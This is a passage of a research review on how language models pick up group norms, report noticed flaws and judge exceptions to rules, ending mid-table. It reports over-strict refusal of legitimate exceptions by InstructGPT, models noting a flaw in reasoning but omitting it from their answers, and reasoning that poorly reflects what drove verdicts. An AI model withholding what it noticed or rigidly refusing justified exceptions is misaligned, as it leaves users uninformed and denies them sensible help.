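Winiarek and colleagues left out easy scenarios. They first showed another model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the final message without the examples of the norm, and dropped the scenario if its reply followed the norm anyway. Without this step, a model could pass with a polite reply, without using the examples in the chat.

The 38 scenarios therefore contain only norms that at least one assistant tends to break by default. Many real groups want sympathy and full answers, which models already give. The average of 33.2% measures how often models adapt when their usual manner is wrong. They would presumably fit into an ordinary chat more often.

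Because of this selection, a model that ignored the examples and behaved like Gemini 3 Pro Preview would pass very few scenarios. A score of one third therefore suggests that models pick up some norms unprompted.

Models may sometimes follow a group's unstated norm by copying earlier messages. In one scenario, members of a running group defend anyone whom Marco insults. Sam tells him that the group is there to support each other, "not tear each other down". When Marco later insults Chloe, Qwen2.5-72B defends her and ends with the same words. It may have understood the norm, or it may have copied Sam, since models tend to repeat text from earlier in a prompt. The judge gives credit either way.

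The judge was probably too strict. The researchers reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 85. They thought 38 of the messages followed the norm, while the judge accepted 29, including three they would have rejected. The true scores may therefore be several points higher.

Another weakness is that Gemini judged Gemini's messages, and models may favour their own writing. But this bias should raise Gemini's scores with or without the hint, so it does not easily explain the large gain. Claude Fable 5 gained 34 points under the same judge, and the overall pattern stayed the same when Claude Opus 4.8 rescored the messages. The two models with the largest gains come from the same companies as the two judges, so a judge from a third company would be a useful further check.

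Two missing comparisons matter more. Winiarek and colleagues report no human score, so we don't know how many people would spot a norm from three messages out of 27. They also include no chats without a hidden norm, so a model that treats any coincidence as a rule would lose no points. In a real group, such a model might stop comforting people because two members had once been too busy to do so.

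Some of these patterns may also not be norms. In Bicchieri's account, a social norm requires people to believe that others think they ought to conform. Students in the exam chat reply to bad news with questions, but that doesn't show that anyone would mind a kind word. Seeing how the group reacts when someone breaks the pattern would settle this.

### When the group objects

In SCENE, the model being tested joins a group chat with three or four other members, all played by Gemini 3 Flash, who know the norm and how to respond to a breach. They may call out the breach directly, make an oblique remark, add a disapproving emoji, change the subject, ignore the message or mock it by imitation. The model being tested can write a message, add a reaction or do nothing. Each chat lasts at most eight rounds, and each of six models took part in 1,000 chats.

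Jacniacki and Bilski measured two things. The *repair rate* is how often the model backs down within three turns of a sanction, by apologising, withdrawing what it said or changing its manner. The second measure is a correlation between two quantities in each chat with at least one breach:

- X is the number of times other members had followed the norm in front of the model before its first breach.
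- Y is the share of the model's later actions that broke the norm again. If it acted eight more times and broke the norm in two of them, Y is 0.25.

The correlation ranges from −1 to 1. A negative value means that models that had seen more examples broke the norm less. An asterisk marks a value that differs reliably from zero.

| Model | Repair rate | Correlation of examples with later breaches |
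|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.33* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.24* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.02 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.01 |

The best and worst models differed much more in how well they recovered from breaking a norm than in whether they broke one. The group sanctioned Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, in 547 chats and Mistral Medium 3.1, the worst, in 573. Since almost every chat with a breach also contained a sanction, both models must have broken a norm in somewhat more than half of their chats.

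Models repaired the mistake 80.4% of the time after a direct callout and 61.4% after mockery. Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often fail to recognise irony as criticism. Another reason could be that a callout identifies the mistake and sometimes the correct behaviour, while a mocked model has to infer that it broke a norm and which one.

Real groups probably give less help than this. Jacniacki and Bilski cite research in which online communities showed disapproval through downvotes, indirect replies and silence rather than by correcting people openly. In the survey by Rai and colleagues, people often expected coworkers and strangers to do nothing about a norm violation.

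The repair rate also lacks a baseline. Models change their manner for many reasons, and SCENE has too few unsanctioned breaches to show how often they would do so without a sanction. In one published chat, Claude Opus 4.7 plays Julian, a member of a software team that answers factual questions in a word or a line. Asked whether the tests are passing, Julian explains in one sentence why they would not catch the fault. The judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, marked this as a breach. It counted Marisol's next message, an offer to run other tests, as ignoring him. Julian then stated the cause of the fault, and the judge counted this as a repair, although the message was longer than the breach. Marisol and Julian may just have been getting on with their work.

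The negative correlation between how late a model first breaks the norm and how often it breaks it afterwards could arise without any learning. A model whose first breach comes late has had more examples to learn from, but the conversation may also have given it few chances to break the norm, in which case later breaches would be rare too. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the four open-weight models faced the same kinds of chat and showed no correlation.

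In some chats, another member breaks the norm and gets sanctioned before the model first acts. Comparing these chats with the rest would be a cleaner test of whether models learn from someone else's mistake, but Jacniacki and Bilski do not report that comparison.

### The assistant's own script

Many of these breaches look like good manners. With a single user, chatbots typically sympathise with a problem, answer the question fully and offer further help. This is in effect the script for being an assistant, and a message such as Elena's could easily trigger it in a group chat. The model would then be following the wrong script for the setting, like a customer who waits for table service in a burger bar.

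In another LoSoNA scenario, a helpful answer can be a mistake. Members of a software team's chat answer simple questions by saying where to look. When Javi asks which category to use for an education stipend, Qwen2.5-72B breaks the norm by naming one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, after the hint about a possible norm, follows it by referring him to the wiki. The judge considers only the norm, not whether the category or the wiki page exists.

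SCENE provides better evidence that default style causes breaches, because its norms come in opposing pairs. One group wants short answers, for example, and another wants detailed ones. A model that was merely bad at following groups should do about equally badly on both sides of a pair. Instead, the models did better on the side that suits an assistant. Averaged over the six models, compliance was:

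- 0.993 when the group used informal address and 0.643 when it used formal address;
- 0.971 when it expected written replies and 0.826 when a brief reaction was enough;
- 0.913 when it wanted detailed answers and 0.817 when it wanted short ones.

All six models broke the norm of formal address more often than the norm of informal address, by 27 to 44 percentage points. The gap is surprising because titles and surnames are easy to see in other people's messages.

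Habitual friendliness is the obvious explanation, but the setting may contribute. A program generated the participants and the situation before the norm was set, so nothing ensured that they suited a formal group. Everyone in the published chats appears under a first name, which gives a model some reason to use first names even if the members address one another more formally.

Good manners can break a norm, as they did for Garfinkel's students at home, but a model that keeps its usual manner is not always making a mistake. Some LoSoNA groups greet bad news with sarcasm, and many people would prefer a model that declined to join in. Both papers warn that a model that adapts too readily could pick up a group's cruelty. An ideal member would notice every norm and follow only the acceptable ones, but when a model doesn't conform, these scores don't show whether it noticed the norm.

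### Seeing a flaw and not mentioning it

Models also overlook, or fail to mention, problems unrelated to manners. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 654 images, each with a request that the image made impossible, ambiguous or misleading. Some requests mention an object that is not in the image, or one of several similar objects without saying which. Others ask for a task that cannot be done safely with the tools shown, or concern an image that contradicts itself. In one example, a user asks for the brand of a lipstick on a web page that gives it as MAC in the title and Petansy in the picture.

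The researchers compared three situations. In the first, the model received only the request. In the second, they asked it a yes-or-no question about the flaw, such as whether the page contained a contradiction. In the third, the model had to ask the user a question before doing anything else. The table shows how often five of the models mentioned or correctly identified the flaw.

| Model | Request only | Direct question about the flaw | Model must ask a question |
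|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5% | 83.5% | 94.6% |
| o4-mini | 34.7% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 65.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 62.6% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 43.0% | 62.9% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the stronger models have the necessary skills but often fail to use them unless asked. The scores for direct questions are inflated, because every request in the set has a flaw. The right answer is always no to "Is the object present?" and always yes to "Is there a contradiction?", so a model that suspected a flaw whenever it was asked about one would score 100%.

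Smaller models may be biased toward one of the two answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 96% of the missing-object questions, where the correct answer is no, but on only 3% of the contradiction questions, where it is yes, so it seems to have answered no to almost everything. Such a bias cannot explain the results of o3 and o4-mini, which did well on both kinds of question.

GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret. When asked directly, it confirmed only 29% of the contradictions. Yet when it had to ask a question, its low rate of missed flaws implies that it asked a relevant one about at least 91% of them. Either the direct question was confusing, or the judge was too lenient with the model's questions.

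The researchers also looked for flaws that a model recognised but left out of its answer. They told the models to write out their reasoning first, then give a separate answer. GPT-4o mentioned the flaw in its reasoning 41% of the time but in its answer only 18% of the time. For o3, the figures were 28% and 13%. In Yan and colleagues' lipstick example, some models noted both brands in their reasoning but named only one in their answer.

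Yan and colleagues suspect that training to comply with users makes models suppress what they have noticed, but the response format offers a simpler explanation. Without separate sections, GPT-4o mentioned the flaw in 35% of its responses and o3 in 31%, close to the figures for their reasoning. With separate sections, the models may have reported about as many flaws, but in the reasoning section, without repeating them in the answer. A user who sees only the answer would still be uninformed, but this would not show that the models suppressed what they noticed.

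Text-only studies find similar gaps. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that commercial models are good at detecting contradictory instructions but often do not tell the user. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), Lee, Kum and colleagues told five small and medium-sized models to play two opposing roles at once, such as a buyer and a seller. When asked whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of their answers, but they left it out of half of their answers when carrying out ordinary tasks in those roles.

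It can be reasonable for a model to let a conflict pass without comment, though. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested 16 models on requests that clashed with what the user had asked for earlier. When nobody told them to look for conflicts, the models handled only 19.8% of these cases correctly on average, and they tended to follow the latest request. But a user who asks for a vegetarian menu and later for a beef recipe may have changed their mind, and many people would also just give them the recipe.

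Models can also flag errors that aren't there. Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, asked models about film clips and put a false detail in some of the questions, such as calling a maroon shirt blue. One answer option was always that a detail was wrong. Seven of the eight open-weight models chose it for at most 16% of the false visual details. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it for 94%, but answered only half of the ordinary visual questions correctly, compared with about 70% for several of the other models. Nguyen and colleagues found that it often rejected true details. They could detect this only because their test included questions with nothing wrong in them. LoSoNA and *Hidden in Plain Sight* include no such questions.

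## Queue-jumping and other cases where a rule's wording and purpose part

A model that objects to every broken rule will produce false positives, because people often accept a breach when there is a good reason for it. For example, a restaurant guest may leave before paying if the fire alarm goes off. To recognise such an exception, a model has to know what the rule protects and what else is at stake. Queues are a convenient test because nearly everyone knows the rule and can think of exceptions to it.

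### Who may go to the front

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 301 people in the United States whether it was acceptable for someone to skip a queue. Of the 25 cases, 12 took place at a deli, 7 outside a bathroom and 6 at airport security. They varied in how long the person would delay the others, how much that person or the people waiting stood to gain, and how often such a situation would arise.

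The researchers also recorded whether the person wanted the main service (at the deli, buying something) and whether they had already queued once. The table shows five of the deli cases, ranked by how often people allowed them.

| Deli case | Wants the main service | Has already queued | Rank among the 12 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diabetic urgently needs sugar | Yes | No | 1 |
| A technician has questions about the oven he is there to repair | No | No | 3 |
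| A diner has dropped his soup spoon and needs another | No | Yes | 4 |
| A diner wants to buy another soda | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| A customer wants to order a sandwich | Yes | No | 12 |

No simple rule fits these answers. "You may skip the queue if you don't want to buy anything" works for the spoon and the soda, but not for the diabetic, who wants to buy something. "You may skip it if you have already queued" fails for the soda and for the diabetic, who has not queued.

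People also disagreed about many of the cases. In a short follow-up with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) trained several programs on the answers. The best program correctly predicted an individual's yes or no about 79% of the time, even when given that person's own estimates of the consequences.

Those estimates included how much better or worse off the people in the queue would be, and what would happen if everyone in the same situation skipped it. The last estimate was most closely related to people's verdicts. If everyone who dropped a spoon went straight to the cashier, the queue would hardly slow down, but if everyone who wanted a soda did so, there would be little point in having a queue. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of reasoning in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, using a virtual world in which characters queue for water.

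Surprisingly, people's estimates of how much the queue-jumper gained had no clear relation to their verdicts. The diabetic ranked first, so need must matter in some cases, but there were few cases in which waiting could be dangerous.

### The diabetic and the rotten apple

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) combined these cases with new ones about children queuing for a snack in a classroom, which another 102 people judged. (This Jin is not the one whose group tested BERT on scripts.) The paper suggests that the purpose of a queue is to hand things out in an orderly, predictable way, giving everyone's claim equal weight.

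A diabetic who urgently needs sugar walks into a deli where people are queuing. He has not waited, and letting him order first would put his claim above everyone else's, which the queue is meant to prevent. But the others would lose only a minute or two, while he could become seriously ill. Of 86 people, 88% said that he could order without waiting. Only 5% would let a traveller skip the security queue when the flight was three hours away.

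A girl in the classroom waits her turn for an apple and gets a rotten one. She isn't in danger, so her need does little to justify going straight to the front. But she has already waited, and sending her to the back would make her wait twice for one good apple when the other children wait once. Letting her go to the front therefore breaks the rule against skipping the queue but serves its purpose. Jin and colleagues say the same of a deli customer who queued and was given the wrong order.

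So letting the diabetic skip the queue sets aside the queue's purpose for something more important, while letting the girl skip it serves that purpose. A model that could only compare costs and benefits might excuse the diabetic but send the girl to the back. It would also struggle with other classroom cases, such as the boy who deliberately threw his snack on the ground and wants another. Like the girl, he has already queued, but he received a good snack.

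### The models of 2022

Jin and colleagues gave 148 cases to the language models of the time. Sixty-six were about queues, and 54 were about damaging a neighbour's property, for example when a stranger offers money for it. The other 28 were about an invented summer camp rule against "cannonballing" (jumping into the pool with knees to chest). The models had to say whether breaking the rule was acceptable, and an answer was correct if it matched the prevailing human judgement. People judged the breach acceptable in 58 of the 148 cases.

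The table gives results for three models and two baselines as percentages. Delphi++ is an extended version of Delphi, the program that gave yelling a negative judgment when no location was specified. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The F1 score here combines the results for "acceptable" and "not acceptable", so a model that always gives the same answer scores poorly.

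| | F1, all cases | F1, queues only | Correct answers | Share of errors that were wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49 | 45 | 49 | 40 |
| Always "not acceptable" | 46 | 33 | 61 | 100 |
| GPT-3 | 52 | 37 | 59 | 81 |
| Delphi++ | 58 | 37 | 62 | 77 |
| InstructGPT | 54 | 42 | 64 | 99 |
| InstructGPT, with questions first | 64 | 62 | 66 | 67 |

InstructGPT rejected nearly every exception. In 79% of its explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning the circumstances that made the case unusual. It judged cannonballing unacceptable on a day with no art class, although the rule existed to protect the class. It also called a girl disrespectful for going to the front of the line to say thank you.

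The last row shows the effect of a longer prompt. Before giving a verdict, InstructGPT had to answer whether the action broke a rule, why the rule existed, who would be better or worse off and by how much, and whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The longer prompt raised its F1 score on the queue cases from 42 to 62.

Over all the cases, however, the share of correct answers rose by less than two points. The averages imply that InstructGPT originally rejected about 52 of the 58 acceptable breaches and allowed only about one of the 90 unacceptable ones. With the questions first, it rejected about 34 acceptable breaches and allowed about 17 unacceptable ones. Much of the longer prompt's effect was therefore to make the model more permissive, which removed about 18 false alarms but added about 16 misses.

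It is also doubtful that the question about the rule's purpose caused the improvement. The prompt included several questions, and InstructGPT was weakest at judging purpose. Its F1 score was 37 for judging whether an action was in keeping with a rule's purpose, below the 42 of random guessing, and 55 for judging how much harm the action would do. The improvement may therefore have come mainly from weighing gains and losses.

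These results show how models handled exceptions in 2022. Later experiments with a different set of rules give a much better picture of current models.

### New shoes and dirty feet

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested 13 models with rules whose wording and purpose can conflict. In one story, an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. Four visitors cover the possible combinations of violating or respecting the rule's wording and its purpose.

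| Visitor | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Walks in with dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Walks in with brand new shoes | Yes | No |
| Walks in barefoot with very dirty feet | No | Yes |
| Walks in barefoot with clean feet | No | No |

The first and last visitors are easy to judge, because wording and purpose agree. A reader's judgments of the other two show how much weight they give to wording and to purpose. Someone who goes only by the wording will say the new shoes break the rule and the dirty feet don't, and someone who goes only by the purpose will say the opposite.

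The other rules concerned dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. The restaurant's sign forbids dogs so that pets don't disturb customers. A blind customer's well-trained guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a customer's naughty monkey does the reverse.

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each character had broken the rule. Both the rule's wording and its purpose affected the ratings given by people and by every model. Among people, violating the rule's wording raised the rating by about three points.

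In a second experiment, Nunes and colleagues used four newer and mostly smaller models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. The lowest correlation between a model's average ratings and the human averages was 0.78, and the median was 0.91.

A high correlation is easier to achieve here than it seems, because wording and purpose agree in half of the stories. Suppose that wording moves people's ratings by three points and purpose moves them by two. A model whose ratings depended only on wording would still have a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings. Purpose had a reliable effect of its own in every model, which is better evidence than the correlation.

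Nunes and colleagues also asked a narrower question than Jin and colleagues did about queues. They asked whether a rule had been broken, whereas Jin and colleagues asked whether breaking it was acceptable. A reader can think that the guide dog broke the rule and that its owner did nothing wrong, so a model could match people's judgments about whether a rule was broken and still condemn the blind customer.

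### Had the models seen the answers?

The original stories and the results of a study that used them were already online, so models might have learned the answers there. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching set of new stories and finished collecting the answers in January 2025. The newest of the four models had a training cut-off of May 2024, so none of them could have been trained on the new stories.

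All four models still used both wording and purpose. They gave wording less weight in the new stories than in the old ones, and people did too, which surprised the researchers. Nunes and colleagues see this as a sign that the models responded to subtle features of the stories as people do. But the difference in people was very small. The effect of wording fell from 3.08 points to 2.78, which explained less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in the ratings. The effect could also only rise or fall, so a match in direction is not that remarkable.

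The new stories rule out word-for-word recall better than they rule out recall of the pattern. In the restaurant story, "No Dogs Permitted" became "Dogs are forbidden", the guide dog became a service dog and the monkey became a parrot. A model that had learned the answers to the old stories could reuse them for the new ones because the stories are so similar. The rule against vehicles in the park is also among the most discussed examples in legal philosophy. A stronger test would use rules that nobody has written about, and the cannonball rule was intended as one.

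In the second experiment, the researchers also checked whether the form of the question mattered. They varied the instructions and reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement instead of strong disagreement. A model that simply answered "6" or "7" whenever someone broke the rule's wording would have reversed its judgements. The effects of wording and purpose remained under all these changes.

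### Four seconds to answer

Time affects how people apply rules. Nunes and colleagues reused data from an earlier experiment in which some people had to answer within four seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The table shows how many percentage points each factor added to the share of people who said the character had broken the rule.

| | Answer within 4 seconds | Wait 15 seconds |
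|---|---|---|
| The action breaks the wording | 48 | 66 |
| The action defeats the purpose | 39 | 24 |

Wording mattered more than purpose in both conditions, but purpose mattered more to people in a hurry than to those who had to wait. The researchers suggest that people have an immediate moral reaction and suppress it when they have time to think. People can therefore grasp a rule's purpose without stopping to reflect.

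Nunes and colleagues gave models the same instructions about time, though these could not hurry a model, which did the same amount of computation for its one-number answer either way. The instructions had no effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. When told to reflect, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro became more likely, as people did, to call an act a violation if it broke only the rule's wording, but they did not match people on acts that broke only its purpose. Of the newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose *more* weight when told to reflect.

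The researchers argue that a model that has mastered the concept of a rule should ignore an irrelevant deadline, and that one that imitates the human pattern may have memorised it. But the researchers had told the models they were participants in a psychological study, so a model that understands rules could still answer as a hurried participant would. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the models have mastered the concept.

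The last experiment tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Wording and purpose affected the judgements of all five models, but effort made a detectable difference only in GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 5. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of wording fell from 79 points at low effort to 69 at high.

The researchers also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning. The models mostly argued from the rule's wording, even when a character had followed the wording but defeated the purpose, and they rarely mentioned the purpose. Yet purpose did affect their verdicts, so the written reasoning seems to be a poor record of what the verdicts depended on.

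### Purposes that nobody states

All of these stories state the purpose of the rule. If a story says the rule is there to keep the floor clean, a model only has to work out whether new shoes will dirty the floor. InstructGPT largely lacked this ability in 2022. Outside these stories, however, signs in restaurants and parks rarely give the reason for a rule, and the norms in earlier sections have no official purpose for a model to read.

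Inferring a rule's purpose is harder because one rule can serve several. A household may ban shoes to keep the floor clean, to spare the neighbours downstairs the noise, or to respect a custom. Wearing brand new shoes inside is harmless if the purpose is cleanliness, doubtful if it is quiet, and a plain violation if it is custom. The rule's wording is the same in each case, so a model has to work out the purpose from context, such as a shrine in the hall or a complaint from the flat below.

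Some people read that a camp banned cannonballs because the noise distracted children in a nearby art tent, and others read that it did so because the splashes ruined the children's pictures. One child is so small that her cannonballs make a big splash but never a loud sound. Her jumps break the rule in both versions, but they defeat its purpose only in the second.

Researchers could use this story to test whether a model can infer the rule's purpose by leaving out the sentence that gives the reason. The story would mention only that the camp had moved the art tent next to the pool, that some pictures had got wet, and that the ban followed the next day. If a model then excused a quiet jump without a splash but not the small child's, it would have inferred the purpose. Researchers should also give the same models the version with the reason stated, to show whether a model that fails has trouble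 inferring the purpose or applying it.

The queue cases come closest to such a test, because they omit the purpose of a queue. InstructGPT's F1 score was 42 on the queue cases and 50 on the pool cases, which included the reason for the rule. With the longer prompt, it scored 62 on the queue cases and 54 on the pool cases. The two sets differ in too many other ways to show whether stating the purpose helped, and the model is long out of date. A current model would very probably explain the purpose of a queue if asked, but that would not show that it considers the purpose unprompted. The car wash question in the next section tests something similar, with a practical goal in place of a rule.

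If models agree with people about how to apply a rule's stated purpose, it is more plausible that they can handle rules whose purpose is unstated, since those also require applying a purpose. But this agreement is no evidence that models can infer the purpose when nobody states it.

### An agent with a test for justified violations

Another approach is to give a model an explicit procedure for deciding when to break a rule. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, did this for characters in a simulated town with streets, traffic lights and officers. A language model controls each character in four stages:

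1. *Perception.* It lists the hazards, officers and other people nearby, with their distances, and rates how severe each hazard is.
2. *Assessment.* It scores the situation from 1 to 100 on five points: the risk of getting caught, what others are doing, what others would think right, the benefit of breaking the rule, and how legitimate a violation would be.
3. *Verdict.* It decides whether to comply or break the rule.
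4. *Emulation.* It carries out the decision, and characters nearby can see the result.

The legitimacy score depends on whether obeying the rule would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether there is no lawful way to achieve the same result. If the score is below the character's threshold, the character must obey the rule, however much it would gain by breaking it. Cautious characters have higher thresholds.

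The researchers simulated a café fire, a fire with officers at some crossings, and an ordinary day on which pedestrians who were 15 minutes late saw others cross on red. They compared the full design with two alternatives, a version without a legitimacy threshold and an ordinary agent built on an earlier design for simulated characters. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as percentages of the moments when a character had to decide.

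| | Full design | No threshold | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a traffic rule to escape the fire | 81 | – | 12 |
| Broke an unrelated rule during the fire | 2 | 21 | 31 |
| Obeyed an officer during the fire | 94 | 78 | 16 |
| Copied the people crossing on red | 4 | 39 | 58 |

The full design was thus much better at telling an emergency from an inconvenience. Results were similar with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B but weaker with GPT-4o mini. Thirty human evaluators rated the full design's decisions at 5.8 out of 7 and the ordinary agent's at 3.4.

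The ordinary agent failed in the fire because it gave the fire a low importance score, not because it was strict about red lights. Its design scores each event for importance, and the instructions associate high scores with events such as a break-up or a college acceptance. The fire scored only about 29 out of 100, so some characters carried on with their day and queued at the red light. The same model, GPT-4o, rated the fire's severity at 87 when the new design prompted it to rate severity.

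These results show that models can follow a procedure for justified violations, but not that they would have used one unprompted. Yehia and colleagues wrote the three criteria into the instructions, and much of their evaluation measured whether the characters followed them. Some of the answers they scored as correct are also debatable. The officers told people to hold back during the fire, and they counted obedience as a success even when the character had judged that breaking the rule was legitimate.

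The criteria also leave out the purpose of the rule. Under them, the diabetic could probably go to the front, since waiting could harm him and the delay to others is short. But a character that applied the three criteria strictly would send the girl with the rotten apple to the back of the queue, since queuing again would do her no real harm. It would also make the visitor with new shoes go barefoot, since the shoes are easy to take off.

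## The car wash question, where a sensible habit defeats the goal

Following a habit can defeat a person's goal even when there is no rule to break. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car, and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). But he should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

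The car wash question tests whether a model follows a routine while missing its purpose. Walking is normally the sensible choice for a short trip because it saves fuel and takes hardly any longer, but walking to a car wash leaves the car behind, which makes the errand pointless. Doing so breaks no social norm, so the question tests this failure separately from knowledge of manners.

### 53 models and 10,000 people

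For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model the question and had it choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Wunderlich ran the test for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. On the first try, 42 models chose walking. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five models chose driving every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 did so sometimes, and 33 never did. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but the newer GPT-5.2 was always wrong.

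Most wrong answers gave the short distance, 50 metres, and the fuel saved as reasons to walk. A few mentioned the car without concluding that it had to be driven to the wash. In Opper's records, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended walking because it would let the user "easily transport your car" to the wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the wash, but still recommended walking.

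The survey company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten tries. Nobody asked the people for their reasons, but some of those who chose walking probably answered without thinking. Others may have pictured the car already at the car wash, since the question doesn't specify where it is, in which case walking would be right.

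Opper's article suggests that models become more reliable when they receive better context, and Opper sells tools for supplying it. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the article's advice. It is less of a reason to doubt the article's counts, because Opper has published the answers and other researchers have found similar failures.

Some of the correct answers are also suspicious. Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving on the first try, but it argued that driving pollutes less because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In the ten later tries, it made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small older model, was right every time, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. A single question whose right answer is to drive can't show whether the small model understood the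 errand better or just tends to recommend driving.

### Moving the car wash further away

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. Suppose the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that chose driving because the car had to be at the car wash should now choose walking, while one that simply favours driving will choose it again.

Their first experiment examined seven open-weight models. The researchers did not let the models write anything, but measured the probability of each answer directly:

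score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. The scores cover 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for both the car wash and a trip to get coffee. The best answer for the coffee trip does depend on the distance. If the need to bring the car determined the decision, the car wash score would be negative at every distance.

In six of the seven models, a short distance could outweigh the need to bring the car. Every model's scores fell with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for coffee, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount, so the need to bring the car had some weight. The table shows three of the seven models.

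| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it favours driving for coffee | The same for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B favoured walking to a car wash 10 metres away by about 130 to 1, if the logarithms are natural. It still favoured walking when the car wash was a kilometre away.

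GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured driving in all six wordings of the car wash question. But it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift toward driving was enough to change its answer. When the errand was to replace a flat tyre, the shift was smaller, and the model favoured walking to a tyre shop 10 metres away. This supports the view of Li and colleagues that its correct answers came from a weak preference for walking rather than a firm understanding of the errand.

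The slope of a curve is weaker evidence than the point where it crosses zero. Someone who knows that the car must come along would be even surer about driving if the car wash were ten kilometres away, so a sound reasoner's score could also fall with distance, but it should never be positive.

The scores also don't reliably predict what a model will write. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving here, but in Opper's test, where it had to give its reasoning, it chose driving only once in ten tries. Several of these models normally reason before they answer, which this experiment didn't allow.

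In two further sweeps on six of the models, the hidden constraint had more influence. One sweep varied the price at a cheap shop that could not do the job, and the other varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase. Most of the models chose correctly at every price or distance, although their scores still changed with the price or distance.

### A couch becomes a lamp

Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions, called HOB, and gave them to 14 models to find out how common such mistakes are. In some questions, the obvious method won't work, such as carrying a sofa on foot. In others, the nearest shop is closed or doesn't offer the service. On questions with a hidden constraint like these, the models were right 84% of the time on average. The average fell to 62% when the constraint was that something, like the car, had to be at the destination.

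HOB also has versions without the constraint, but they differ from the originals by ten words on average, so other changes in the text could affect the answer. The researchers therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs whose two versions never differ in length by more than two words. In one pair, the user has to move a couch that is too heavy to carry. Changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the difficulty and makes the simpler option the better one.

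Human raters decided which answers were right. Five judged each version, and a scenario could enter the set only if at least four agreed on the best action and the edit reversed their choice. Two other people compared the versions side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidate scenarios, 100 passed. In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times, choosing between two options.

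The researchers score the models with two rates. The first, pA, is how often a model chooses the action that respects the constraint when the constraint applies. The second, pR, is how often it chooses that same action after the edit has removed the constraint. A good model has a high pA and a low pR. The difference between them is its *selectivity*:

S = pA − pR

Averaging the model's accuracy on the two versions gives its balanced accuracy:

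balanced accuracy = [pA + (1 − pR)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Claude Opus 4.6 has a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, so its selectivity is 0.82 and its balanced accuracy is 0.91. GPT-5.4 has a pA of 0.92 and a pR of 0.31, so its selectivity is 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is about 0.81. The human raters have a pA of 0.96 and a pR of 0.10, so their selectivity is 0.86 and their balanced accuracy is 0.93.

The table adds two other models and a hypothetical one that always makes the cautious choice, acting as if the constraint applied. The last column is pA minus the balanced accuracy. The last three columns use the rounded rates, so they differ slightly from the published values.

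| | pA | pR | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | pA minus balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.930 | 0.030 |
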